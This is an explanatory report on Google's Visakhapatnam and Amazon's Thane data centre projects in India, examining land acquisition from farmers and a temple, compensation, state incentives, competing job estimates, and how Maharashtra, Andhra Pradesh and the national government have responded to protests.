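Amazon bought a former factory site in Thane from a property developer. In Visakhapatnam, the state assembled Google's sites itself, partly from land held by Dalit farmers and a temple. It also offered the project incentives worth up to Rs 22,002 crore, a quarter of the approved cost. The companies expect to employ 1,725 people permanently at the three sites. Officials prefer to cite a figure of 188,220 jobs, which comes partly from Google's modelling and is about eleven times what Google's usual rule of thumb would give.

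### How the allotment grew

Andhra Pradesh first set aside 480 acres for Google's project, later raised this to 601.4 acres, and then trimmed the Rambilli site. *Andhra Pradesh government allots 91 acres for logistics park* (Peri, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the state also allotted 91.38 acres near Tarluvada for a logistics park to serve the hub. Including the park, which the usual totals omit, the land comes to about 683 acres.

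### The temple's 160 acres

The land at Adavivaram and Mudasarlova belongs to the Simhachalam temple, a major Hindu shrine near Visakhapatnam. In October 2025 the state was expected to give the temple other land in exchange, according to The Federal's *Why a nondescript village in Andhra is pinning its hopes*. The temple authorities leased out the site instead. The News Minute's *Google-Adani data centre* reported that the state's industrial land agency, APIIC, allotted the site to the project in April 2026 and then leased it to the Adani company that will build there. BehanBox's *Distributing Land Like Candy* (2026) reports that satellite images show clearing began in February, two months before the allotment.

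Bolisetty Satyanarayana, who has asked the High Court to cancel the allotment, says an earlier order forbids anyone to alienate the land without the court's permission. The state answers that the temple has only leased the land, for about Rs 26 crore a year, Mint reported. This defence may fail, because a long lease can keep an owner off its land for generations. The outcome probably depends on whether the earlier order covers leases.

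The rent is about Rs 16 lakh an acre a year (a lakh is 100,000). In three years the temple would collect roughly as much per acre as the state offered Tarluvada's farmers to give up their land permanently, and it would still own the land. The temple's site is closer to the city and should be worth more, but the state could have offered the farmers a lease too.

A leader of the Communist Party of India (Marxist) also alleges that someone has fenced off seven acres of municipal land at the site, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Data Centre Sparks Land Row As CPM Leader Alleges Illegal Allocation*. The city's survey records should quickly show whether the allegation is true.

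### Who lost land at Tarluvada

Much of the farmland at Tarluvada was "assigned" land, which the state grants to landless families to farm. A 1977 law bars them from selling it. Residents told Deccan Chronicle that the original 308 acres included about 111 acres of assigned land and 88 that people farmed without a title. The rest was vacant or unclaimed.

Activists usually say that Dalit families lost about 200 acres, the total of the assigned and untitled land. The state probably granted closer to 100 acres in the 1970s, since about 50 families received two acres each. The difference affects compensation. Relli Ramakrishna told BehanBox that her family gave up four acres and was paid for two.

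The state first set a base rate of Rs 17 lakh an acre, then raised it to Rs 20 lakh after farmers objected. It paid two and a half times the base rate, so the offer rose from about Rs 42 lakh to Rs 50 lakh an acre. Officials then deducted Rs 10 lakh in exchange for a fifth of an acre elsewhere. The terms of this exchange are fair, because they value the new land at the same Rs 50 lakh an acre, but Pyla Kondamma says the state made the deduction and has not handed over the land.

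Kondamma also disputes the measurements. Her family farmed two acres, its title recorded 1.8, and the official survey found 1.6. At Rs 40 lakh an acre, the missing 0.4 acres would be worth Rs 16 lakh.

The money is substantial compared with what the land earned. Kondamma's family made about Rs 80,000 an acre each year after expenses, so Rs 40 lakh equals fifty years of farm income. But families with five or six children have to divide it, and she expects each person to get Rs 10 lakh at most. Without land, they depend on wage work at about Rs 300 a day, when there is any. They would also struggle to buy another farm nearby, because a property developer told The Federal that land values in Tarluvada had doubled in many cases. (Developers have an interest in saying so.)

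Some of their neighbours are happier. Bali Venkatrao, who gave up 4.08 acres of assigned land, said he was satisfied with the terms. Bali Venkatraju gave up 11 acres and expected his remaining land to gain value. Both spoke in 2025, before they could know whether the state would keep its promises. Jacobin's *The Human Cost of Google's AI Expansion* (2026) reports that P. Bangarama's family is building a house with its compensation.

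*Tarluvada IT Hub* (Yasaswini, 2026) reported that officials cite written consent from 51 landholders. The signatures are weak evidence that people agreed freely, because officials had warned that anyone who refused would lose both the land and the compensation. That warning appears to be wrong, because India's land acquisition law of 2013 counts people with rights to assigned land as landowners, who are entitled to compensation. The law also requires a study of the social effects and the consent of most affected families for many projects, but Andhra Pradesh has exempted projects in industrial corridors from both.

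People who farmed government land without a title may have fared worst. In January 2026 Deccan Chronicle's *Land acquisition for Google picks up in Tarluwada* counted 520 of them, who had each been offered a house plot of three cents (0.03 acres). By April they had received nothing, according to Sakshi, a Telugu newspaper hostile to Chief Minister Naidu. Sakshi also implies that each had farmed an acre, which can't be right, because the whole site is much smaller than 520 acres. Some had official permission to be there. Bali Suramma told Sakshi that a district agency gave poor women an acre each in 2001 to plant trees.

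The state could probably keep its promises with land it already has. It acquired about 308 acres at Tarluvada and handed over 266.6 for the data centre, which leaves around 42. The 520 house plots would take about 16 acres, and giving a fifth of an acre for every acre of assigned land would take another 22. Some of the remaining land may be too steep to use, but officials should at least explain the delay.

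### The Thane site and the price of flats

Amazon bought its Thane plot from a developer that wanted to sell, paying about seventy times as much per acre as the state offered for land in Tarluvada. Residents in Thane object to what the city has allowed on the plot.

Neither Amazon nor the municipal corporation seems to have explained which zoning rule permits a data centre there. Perhaps the plot kept its industrial zoning when the chemical factory closed, while the city allowed housing around it. The city may also have treated the data centre as an ordinary IT building. Some state governments have eased their land-use rules as India competes for data centres, according to DW. The corporation could clear this up by publishing the plot's zone and the rule it applied.

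Navi Mumbai's municipal commissioner, Kailash Shinde, told The Indian Express that most of the city's data centres had replaced factories. A regional official contrasted those industrial areas with Thane's residential setting and said the Amazon project would need "extra precautions", without naming any.

There is little evidence on whether the data centre has lowered the price of nearby flats. Atul Jadhav, a broker, told Reuters in the report carried by Arab News that buyers' worries about views and property values may be hurting resale prices, but he gave no figures. A fair test would compare registered sales of flats facing the site with sales of similar flats on the other side of the same complex, before and after the protests began. Even a small fall would matter to the owners. If 3,000 flats worth Rs 1 crore each lost 5 per cent of their value, the total loss would be Rs 150 crore,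 or about 0.3 per cent of the data centre's reported cost.

### What Andhra Pradesh offered Google

The state's IT department set out the incentives in an October 2025 order, which The Week quoted. The table lists the main terms and the limits reported for each.

| Incentive | Terms | Limit (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|
| State sales tax (SGST) on construction and leasing | Refunded for 10 years | 3,990, including 2,245 for construction |
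| Plant and machinery | State pays 10 per cent of the cost, over 10 years | 2,129 |
| Electricity price | One rupee off each unit for 10 years, and for 5 more if Google meets its targets | 4,800 |
| Electricity duty, transmission charges and some surcharges | Exempt for 15 to 20 years | None reported |
| Land | 25 per cent off the original 480 acres | None reported |
| Stamp duty and registration | Exempt | None reported |
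| Water | 25 per cent off for 10 years | None reported |
| Whole package | | 22,002 |

Google's subsidiary asked the state to let its partners claim the incentives too, according to Outlook Business' *Andhra Govt Allots 480 Acres for Adani-Google AI Data Centre in Visakhapatnam*.

Electricity probably makes up most of the package. The individual limits add up to Rs 10,919 crore, about half the total. The land discount would be worth only Rs 60 crore at Tarluvada's price of Rs 50 lakh an acre, so the exemptions from electricity charges must cover most of the rest if the state expects to pay out the full amount.

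The electricity discount is capped at Rs 4,800 crore. One gigawatt of capacity running at full load would reach that cap in about five and a half years, well before the discount is due to end.

The News Minute's *Inside the subsidies for Google's Vizag data centre amid Andhra-Karnataka spar* quotes a state official as saying that other states offer similar benefits. This is true of several benefits, but Andhra Pradesh's terms are more generous. Maharashtra takes a rupee off each unit of electricity for five years, compared with up to fifteen years for Google. Tamil Nadu and Karnataka subsidise up to 10 acres of land. A Karnataka official said the state does not refund state goods and services tax (SGST).

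Priyank Kharge, Karnataka's IT minister, asked whether any state could afford such incentives. Andhra Pradesh probably can, though it is harder to say whether the project is worth the money. Spread over 15 years, Rs 22,002 crore is about Rs 1,470 crore a year, less than 1 per cent of the Rs 1.61 lakh crore (1.61 trillion rupees) that Kharge said Andhra Pradesh had borrowed in a single year.

Amazon bought its land in Thane privately, so it did not need a land discount. If it qualifies for Maharashtra's electricity discount, it could save about Rs 1,300 crore over five years, assuming the data centre runs at 70 per cent load.

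The national government's 2026 budget added a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that use data centres in India. It covers only services to customers overseas, DW reported, so Google and Amazon would still pay tax on sales to Indian customers. Google gains less from the holiday the more its Visakhapatnam hub serves Indian hospitals and businesses, as the company says it will.

### Where the 188,220 jobs come from

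Deccan Herald attributes the figure to the consultancy Access Partnership and Google's economic modelling. It is a yearly average for 2028 to 2032 and counts direct and indirect jobs in construction, data centre operations, engineering, IT services and suppliers. Many of the jobs would therefore end when construction ends.

Politicians have given very different job estimates. In April 2026, Andhra Pradesh's IT minister, Nara Lokesh, promised at least 200,000 direct and indirect jobs, Jacob reported in *Google to power AI corridor in Andhra with $15 bn Vizag project*. Pemmasani Chandrasekhar, a national minister, had earlier expected 5,000 to 6,000 direct jobs and 20,000 to 30,000 in total, according to Lokmat Times.

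The permanent workforce would be much smaller. Human Rights Forum's *Suspend Environmental Clearances to Hyperscale Data Parks* cites official figures of 650 permanent jobs at Rambilli and 575 at Tarluvada. The forum gives a total of 1,725, taken from company documents, which leaves 500 for the third site.

Google executive Alexander Smith told AFP, in the Gulf News report, that each job inside a Google data centre supports nine more in the surrounding community. At that ratio, 1,725 permanent jobs would mean 17,250 in total. Smith also said that an average Google data centre development employs about 4,200 construction workers a year. Three such developments at once would bring the total to about 30,000, which is the top of Chandrasekhar's range and less than a sixth of 188,220.

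| Jobs counted | Number | Maximum subsidy per job |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs at the three sites | 1,725 | Rs 12.8 crore (about $1.4 million) |
| Permanent jobs plus nine others for each | 17,250 | Rs 1.3 crore |
| Chandrasekhar's total | 20,000 to 30,000 | Rs 73 lakh to Rs 1.1 crore |
| Access Partnership and Google's yearly average | 188,220 | Rs 11.7 lakh |

The figure of 17,250 is probably the fairest of these for the long term. The ratio is similar in Virginia, where Google's two data centres employ about 400 people directly and support roughly 3,100 indirect jobs, according to a Google report cited in Human Rights Forum's *Google Data Center represents a looming environmental, economic disaster*.

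If Amazon employed as many people per megawatt as the companies expect to in Visakhapatnam, the Thane data centre would have about 340 permanent jobs. Its declared water use suggests a similar number, since 10,000 litres a day for staff would supply about 220 people at 45 litres each, a standard allowance for Indian offices. The villagers who hoped Amazon would replace the thousands of livelihoods lost with the chemical factory will probably be disappointed.

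Local people may not get the better jobs. BehanBox reported that in Mekaguda, in neighbouring Telangana, an engineer whose family sold land for a data centre now works at one as a security officer. Kondamma asked whether the jobs promised in Tarluvada would be cleaning work.

### The best case for the projects

Jobs are a poor measure of a data centre's value, because companies build data centres for computing. Access Partnership and Google estimate that the Visakhapatnam hub will add Rs 10,518 crore a year to the state's economy between 2028 and 2032. They expect another Rs 9,553 crore a year from businesses made more productive by Google's cloud services. The second estimate is less certain, since businesses in Andhra Pradesh can already use Google's cloud from data centres elsewhere.

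Local suppliers could gain too. Computers probably account for most of the project's cost, and if Google imports them, most of the advertised investment will go abroad. Google has promised to favour local suppliers. The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Google and the state announced plans to assemble AI hardware locally and support small businesses. Assembly plants could employ far more people than the data centres, but they are still only planned.

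The undersea cables may be the most lasting benefit. Smith said they would make Andhra Pradesh India's third major landing point, and other companies could use the better connections even if Google's data centres employed few people. State officials hope the hub will attract technology firms, as earlier large investments did in other cities. In the 1990s Naidu built HITEC City, a technology district in Hyderabad, on land taken from 17 villages. But HITEC City filled with offices, which need many more workers than data centres.

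The state would also collect more tax. Indian states typically raise about 7 per cent of their economic output in taxes of their own. If Andhra Pradesh did the same on both estimated gains, it would collect about Rs 1,400 crore a year, nearly enough to cover the average yearly cost of the incentives. Without the cloud gains, it would recover only about half of that cost. The state could come out ahead later, because Google designs its data centres to run for at least 20 years and most of the incentives end sooner.

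Google might also have accepted smaller incentives. When Smith explained why the company chose Visakhapatnam, he mentioned customers, skilled workers, clean energy, local partnerships and the coast, but not the incentives.

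## How the state and national governments responded

No government has stopped or moved any of the data centres in Thane or Visakhapatnam. Maharashtra appointed an expert committee in October 2026 but kept approving new projects. Its pollution board is drafting rules to keep future data centres away from homes. Andhra Pradesh has mostly defended Google's project. The national government said in October that it would issue a data centre policy. Reuters linked the announcement to the protests, but the minister who made it did not, and officials had drafted such a policy as early as 2020.

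### Maharashtra promises a committee

On 25 June 2026, before the mass protests, Maharashtra's industries minister, Uday Samant, told the upper house of the state legislature that the government would set up a panel on data centres' water use and environmental effects. The government would ask Anil Kakodkar, a prominent scientist, to lead the panel, The Free Press Journal reported. Samant was answering Manisha Kayande of the Shiv Sena, a party in the ruling alliance. Members of the house were worried about rising temperatures, noise and the effect on residents' daily lives, according to a Marathi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026).

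That was six days after Jitendra Awhad's press conference against the Thane project, and more than three weeks before the human chain of 18 July. Hindustan Times later wrote that the government had formed the committee after a protest that Aaditya Thackeray joined. This is correct, but Samant had promised the committee more than two months before that protest. Early opposition in Thane may have prompted Kayande's question. The later protests can only have affected how soon the government kept the promise, which took three and a half months.

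Samant also said that data centres would get drinking water only for their staff and would have to treat and reuse wastewater for their operations. He said the government had given similar directions to Amazon and the investment firm Blackstone, and that both had agreed to bear the costs. Amazon's permit for 10,000 litres of drinking water a day in Thane is consistent with these directions. Residents could trust the directions more if the government published them or wrote them into permits.

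The state had reason to study water. Its planned data centres would need about 856 million litres a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Maharashtra government bets on ₹16.7 lakh crore data centre push*, published the same month. At Mumbai's rate, 6.3 million people use that much at home. At the rate of water use Amazon gives for Thane, the same amount would supply about 2,900 GW of data centres, more than five times India's generating capacity. So the state must expect many of its data centres to cool with water, whatever Amazon does in Thane.

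### The Kakodkar committee

The government set up the committee on 12 October, with 17 members. Press reports identify 14 of them:

| Background | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Anil Kakodkar, former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission | 1 |
| State departments | Senior civil servants for energy, water resources, industries, and environment | 4 |
| Other state bodies | The commissioner of industries and the heads of the industrial development corporation, the electricity distribution company and the transmission company | 4 |
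| Researchers | S. Venkata Mohan of the National Environmental Engineering Research Institute, M. V. Rane of IIT Bombay and Shamita Kumar of Bharati Vidyapeeth's environment institute | 3 |
| Data centre companies | Prasad Kalyanaraman, a vice president of Amazon Web Services, and Srinivasa P, a senior vice president at Yotta Data Services | 2 |

None of these 14 committee members appears to represent residents. The other three probably don't either, because Thackeray asked the government to add local organisations after it had appointed the committee.

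Kalyanaraman's company is building the data centre that people in Thane are protesting against. Yotta plans a 2,200 MW data centre at Panvel, also in the Mumbai region. The committee needs people who know how data centres work, but it could have heard them as witnesses without giving them seats. The industries department and the industrial development corporation also have the job of attracting investment to the state. Residents who already distrust the approvals have little reason to trust a committee with these members.

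Kakodkar could make up for some of this. ETV Bharat reported that the committee can form subcommittees, demand information from government departments and consult research institutes. A subcommittee could hold the public meeting that Wake Up Thanekar has requested since July, and the departments could hand over the water agreement and the grid studies.

The committee's main task is to study scientifically how data centres affect water, energy, air quality, noise and local ecosystems. It must also look at good practice in India and abroad, water reuse and alternative cooling, and write guidelines for greener data centres. The government also wants a standard procedure for data centre projects, and proposals for local jobs, training and company-funded community programmes.

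The reported tasks also include examining "public misconceptions" about data centres and providing guidelines on informing residents and elected representatives, according to Hindustan Times. The public does have some misconceptions, such as the belief that Amazon would take 12 million litres of drinking water a day. But Amazon's statement that its heat will not warm nearby communities also looks wrong, and none of the reported tasks is to check what companies tell the public. In his letter of 21 October, the opposition MP Sanjay Raut had asked for impartial experts to verify Amazon's claim of cooling without water, according to ETV Bharat.

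The committee's reported tasks also don't include reviewing the Thane site or its permits. It will make recommendations about data centres in general, so even a very critical report might leave Amazon's project where it is.

The final report is due within three months of the order, by about 12 January 2027. No interim findings seem to have come out by early December.

### Twelve more approvals and no pause in Thane

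At about the time it appointed the committee, the state approved 12 more data centre projects. It had issued letters of intent for them, and all but one are in the Mumbai Metropolitan Region. The largest by area is a data centre park that the developer Lodha plans at Ambernath on about 266 hectares, roughly twelve times the area of Amazon's site in Thane. (Hindustan Times counted 32 operating and proposed data centres after these approvals, but its June article had 20 operating and 44 more under way or planned, so the lower count probably leaves out most of the projects.)

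A letter of intent is an early step, and the projects will still need environmental clearances. At least one project is in an industrial area of Navi Mumbai, the kind of place where the Thane protesters want Amazon to go. Even so, the government could have waited three months for its own experts. Each approval before January gives another company reason to expect that the new guidelines will not hinder it.

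Chief Minister Devendra Fadnavis wants 60 per cent of India's data centres to be in the Mumbai region, which now has 49 per cent of the country's capacity. Samant told the legislature that the state's long-term plan is for 30 to 40 GW, around 20 times the capacity operating in all of India today. If a committee found that the region lacks the water or power for this, its finding would conflict directly with the government's plans.

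Work in Thane has continued. In his letter of 22 October, Thackeray complained that people in Thane and nearby Uran go without water on some days while the government refuses to stop projects like Amazon's, The Indian Express reported. He asked for a stay, and also asked what criteria the state uses to approve data centres and what say local governments and citizens have in the decision. Raut wanted an open public hearing, and alleged that people were threatening residents who spoke out against the project. The report of Raut's letter gives no names or incidents, so the allegation is hard to judge, but it is serious enough for the police to look into.

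Fadnavis does not appear to have answered either letter publicly.

### Rules on where data centres can go

In September the Maharashtra Pollution Control Board was working with IIT Bombay on a state data centre policy that would require buffer zones between data centres and housing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra To Soon Have A Data Centre Policy*. This less prominent effort may do more about the protesters' main complaint, the location. The board also wanted to require recycled water for cooling and barriers against low-frequency hum, and it was considering ways to monitor heat around the sites. It expected to finish the policy in a few months.

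The newspaper presents the Thane protests as the direct background to these rules. The board's chairman, Siddhesh Kadam, said that environmental problems from data centres were "a matter of concern" but that the state also wanted the investment. He said the board had learned from developed countries that already have data centres.

Amazon's site would fail almost any buffer rule, since it shares a boundary wall with a complex of 3,000 flats. The plan is awkward for the government because its own pollution board now wants to prevent what other officials allowed in Balkum. But the siting rules are for future data centres, which the state would only "encourage" to stay away from crowded areas. Rules on noise and heat could help Amazon's neighbours more, because the board could apply them to a data centre already running.

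The board, through its policy, and the Kakodkar committee are both supposed to produce a standard procedure for data centres at about the same time, and it is unclear how the two will fit together. If the board requires a buffer and the committee does not, the government will have to choose between them.

### What the national government said on 14 October

Until the autumn, the national government saw no need for special environmental rules for data centres. On 6 August the junior environment minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told the upper house of parliament in a written reply that large AI data centres already need clearance under the rules for buildings. According to Prokerala's *Large AI data centres require environmental clearance* (2026), he said the experts who examine building projects consider fresh water supply and wastewater reuse. He also mentioned a working group on energy and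 water use in digital infrastructure. The News Minute's *No separate environmental clearance framework for AI data centres* (2026) reported that the government had indicated it did not plan a separate clearance for data centres.

Singh said in his reply that data centres can also come under the rules for townships and area development projects of more than 50 hectares. This could help the opponents of Google's sites, because all three are larger than that and his reply weakens the argument that those rules are only for housing layouts.

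A different ministry announced the policy ten weeks later. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, was speaking in New Delhi at a Central Electricity Authority conference on using AI in the power sector. *Green power generation struggling to keep pace with AI growth*, a report by the news agency ANI in The Tribune, quotes him as saying that the government was "rolling out a policy for data centers" and that it was doing so "because we think India is a very fertile ground for hyperscaler data centers".

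"In some countries, the data centers are taking away the power used by consumers," he said, who then have to pay more for electricity. "So we don't want to get into that." He also warned that green power was growing too slowly to meet future demand, and predicted that countries with plenty of green power would have an edge in AI.

Prasada did not say what the policy would contain or when the government would publish it. In the remarks reporters quoted, he did not mention Thane, Visakhapatnam, Amazon, Google or any protest.

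Reuters linked the government's planned data centre policy to the protests. Its report, carried in Business Standard's *Govt to roll out data centre policy as concerns grow* (2026), says the move "follows protests by residents in cities such as Mumbai and Visakhapatnam". "Follows" may mean only that the protests came first. Business Today's *India plans data centre policy* says the government is planning the policy "following the protests", while Mint wrote more cautiously that the announcement came "amid" them. Both credit Reuters, so they are not separate evidence that the protests influenced the government.

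### Did the protests cause the policy?

The IT ministry (MeitY) circulated a draft data centre policy in November 2020, more than five years before the Thane protests. The stated vision of the draft, *Data Centre Policy 2020*, was to make India a global data centre hub, attract investment and support the digital economy. A later background note from the government's press office, PIB, repeats those aims.

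The government never put the 2020 draft into effect. In August 2025 the ministry began consulting companies again, according to Computer Weekly's *India revives national datacentre policy amid AI push*. The ministry wanted to replace more than 30 permissions with a single application and to create four special zones that would draw data centres away from the biggest cities. It expected to finish the policy by the end of that year.

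Aryan reported in *Govt proposes tax exemption of up to 20 years* that a new draft policy in September 2025 offered developers tax exemptions of up to 20 years if they met targets for capacity, energy efficiency and jobs. The ministry also wanted states to set aside land for data centres near industrial corridors and technology hubs. Doing so might have kept Amazon's data centre out of Balkum, but the purpose was to make building easier. The government has since granted a tax break of similar length in its 2026 budget, though to foreign cloud companies, so it introduced one of the main attractions for investors before the policy was in place.

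The protests could still have affected the timing or emphasis. The 2025 draft reportedly included steps to secure electricity for data centres but nothing to protect other customers' bills, and a year later the minister was promising to protect them. The policy was also nearly a year late by then, and public anger could have prompted an announcement.

There are other explanations for the emphasis on electricity, though. The IT ministry was already discussing data centres' energy needs with the power ministry by early May 2026, before the organised campaign in Thane began. The IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said then that building the substations to connect them was an even bigger problem, according to PSU Watch's *IT Ministry in talks with Power Ministry*. Prasada was also addressing a conference of electricity officials.

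More importantly, he did not address water, noise, land or the lack of public hearings in the quoted remarks, though the campaigners in Thane and Visakhapatnam complain about these at least as much as about electricity. A minister answering the protesters would probably have mentioned water. The protests may have brought the announcement forward or made the government more careful about bills, but there is little evidence for either. The case for the protests' influence will be much stronger if the policy itself contains siting rules, limits on water or a right to a hearing, none of which appear in the reports of the earlier drafts.

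The policy does not seem to have come out by early December. *Modi Govt's Push for Data Centres* (2026), an opinion article published on 27 November, was still asking whether India had examined the long-term costs before offering tax breaks and land.

### The framework for states

On the day of Prasada's speech, NITI Aayog, the national government's policy institute, published a framework advising states on power, water, location, economic value and administration for data centres. It says that before approving a data centre, a state should work out how much water the area will have over the next 20 to 30 years and make sure that existing users keep their supply. The state should allow a data centre to draw more power only once the necessary grid upgrades are working. Large campuses should have a community impact study, and states should mark out zones for data centres and areas where they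 are restricted, according to Hindustan Times' *States asked to assess resources before clearing data centres*. States should also subtract what they give a company from what they expect to gain, and pay incentives only for results.

Many of these recommendations match what residents have been asking for:

| Complaint | What NITI Aayog recommends | How far it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Homes will lose water | No allocation that cuts existing users' dependable supply; meters and independent checks in dry areas | A great deal, if states publish the results |
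| Power cuts will get worse | Grid upgrades first; equipment for automatic cuts in a data centre's demand when power is short | A great deal |
| Households will pay for the grid | Developers pay for lines built only for them and share the cost of other upgrades | Partly, since it depends on how regulators divide the shared costs |
| The site is next to homes | Designated zones, and limits where land uses conflict | Only for future sites |
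| Noise and diesel exhaust | A community impact study and a gradual move away from diesel | Partly, as press accounts mention no limits on noise |
| Nobody asked us | Consultation and a way to file complaints | Partly, because it creates no legal right to a hearing |
| Large subsidies for few jobs | Payments tied to jobs, local purchasing and efficiency | A great deal for new deals |

The advice on power would apply to any data centre above 20 MW, including Amazon's 422 MW one in Thane. If Maharashtra adopted it, the grid operator could reduce the data centre's demand in a shortage before cutting power to nearby flats. The data centre might then run diesel generators that residents could hear, so the state would also need to follow the advice on replacing diesel.

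The water study would have the most value in Visakhapatnam. Andhra Pradesh's ministers have repeatedly changed their estimates of how much water the region's data centres will need, and a published water balance would show which estimate, if any, the rivers and reservoirs could support. E. A. S. Sarma, a retired civil servant who opposes the projects, has called for an independent audit covering drinking water, irrigation, industry and population growth, according to Outlook India's *Why NITI Aayog Wants States to Check Power, Water*. NITI Aayog recommends a similar study, but the state would carry it out, and only the checks on water sources in dry areas would have to be independent.

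States don't have to follow NITI Aayog's framework. In a post quoted in *India’s Data Centre Boom* (Gupta, 2026), NITI Aayog described it as a way to support decisions "without adding another layer of regulation". States can adapt it to their own priorities, and Maharashtra and Andhra Pradesh have made attracting data centres a priority. They are competing for the same companies, so a state that insisted on long water studies might fear losing a project to one that didn't. A binding national policy could remove that fear by holding every state to the same minimum standard.

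NITI Aayog also wants faster approvals and recommends a single online system with time limits. One of its fellows, Debjani Ghosh, told The Indian Express that the aim was "not more regulation, but better decisions, smarter incentives". Approvals were already fast in Visakhapatnam, where the state cleared two of Google's sites in nine days. *States must assess resource needs before approving data centres* (Raj, 2026) reports that states should also publish a list of every clearance a data centre needs and the authority responsible for each. People in Thane could have used such a list to find out which office to ask.

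NITI Aayog proposes that the IT ministry lead periodic audits of whether operators keep their commitments. Amazon's promise not to use water for cooling in Thane and Google's promise to use air cooling in Visakhapatnam would be obvious candidates. The IT ministry is also trying to attract these companies, so the audits would be more convincing if someone else carried them out and the ministry had to publish the results.
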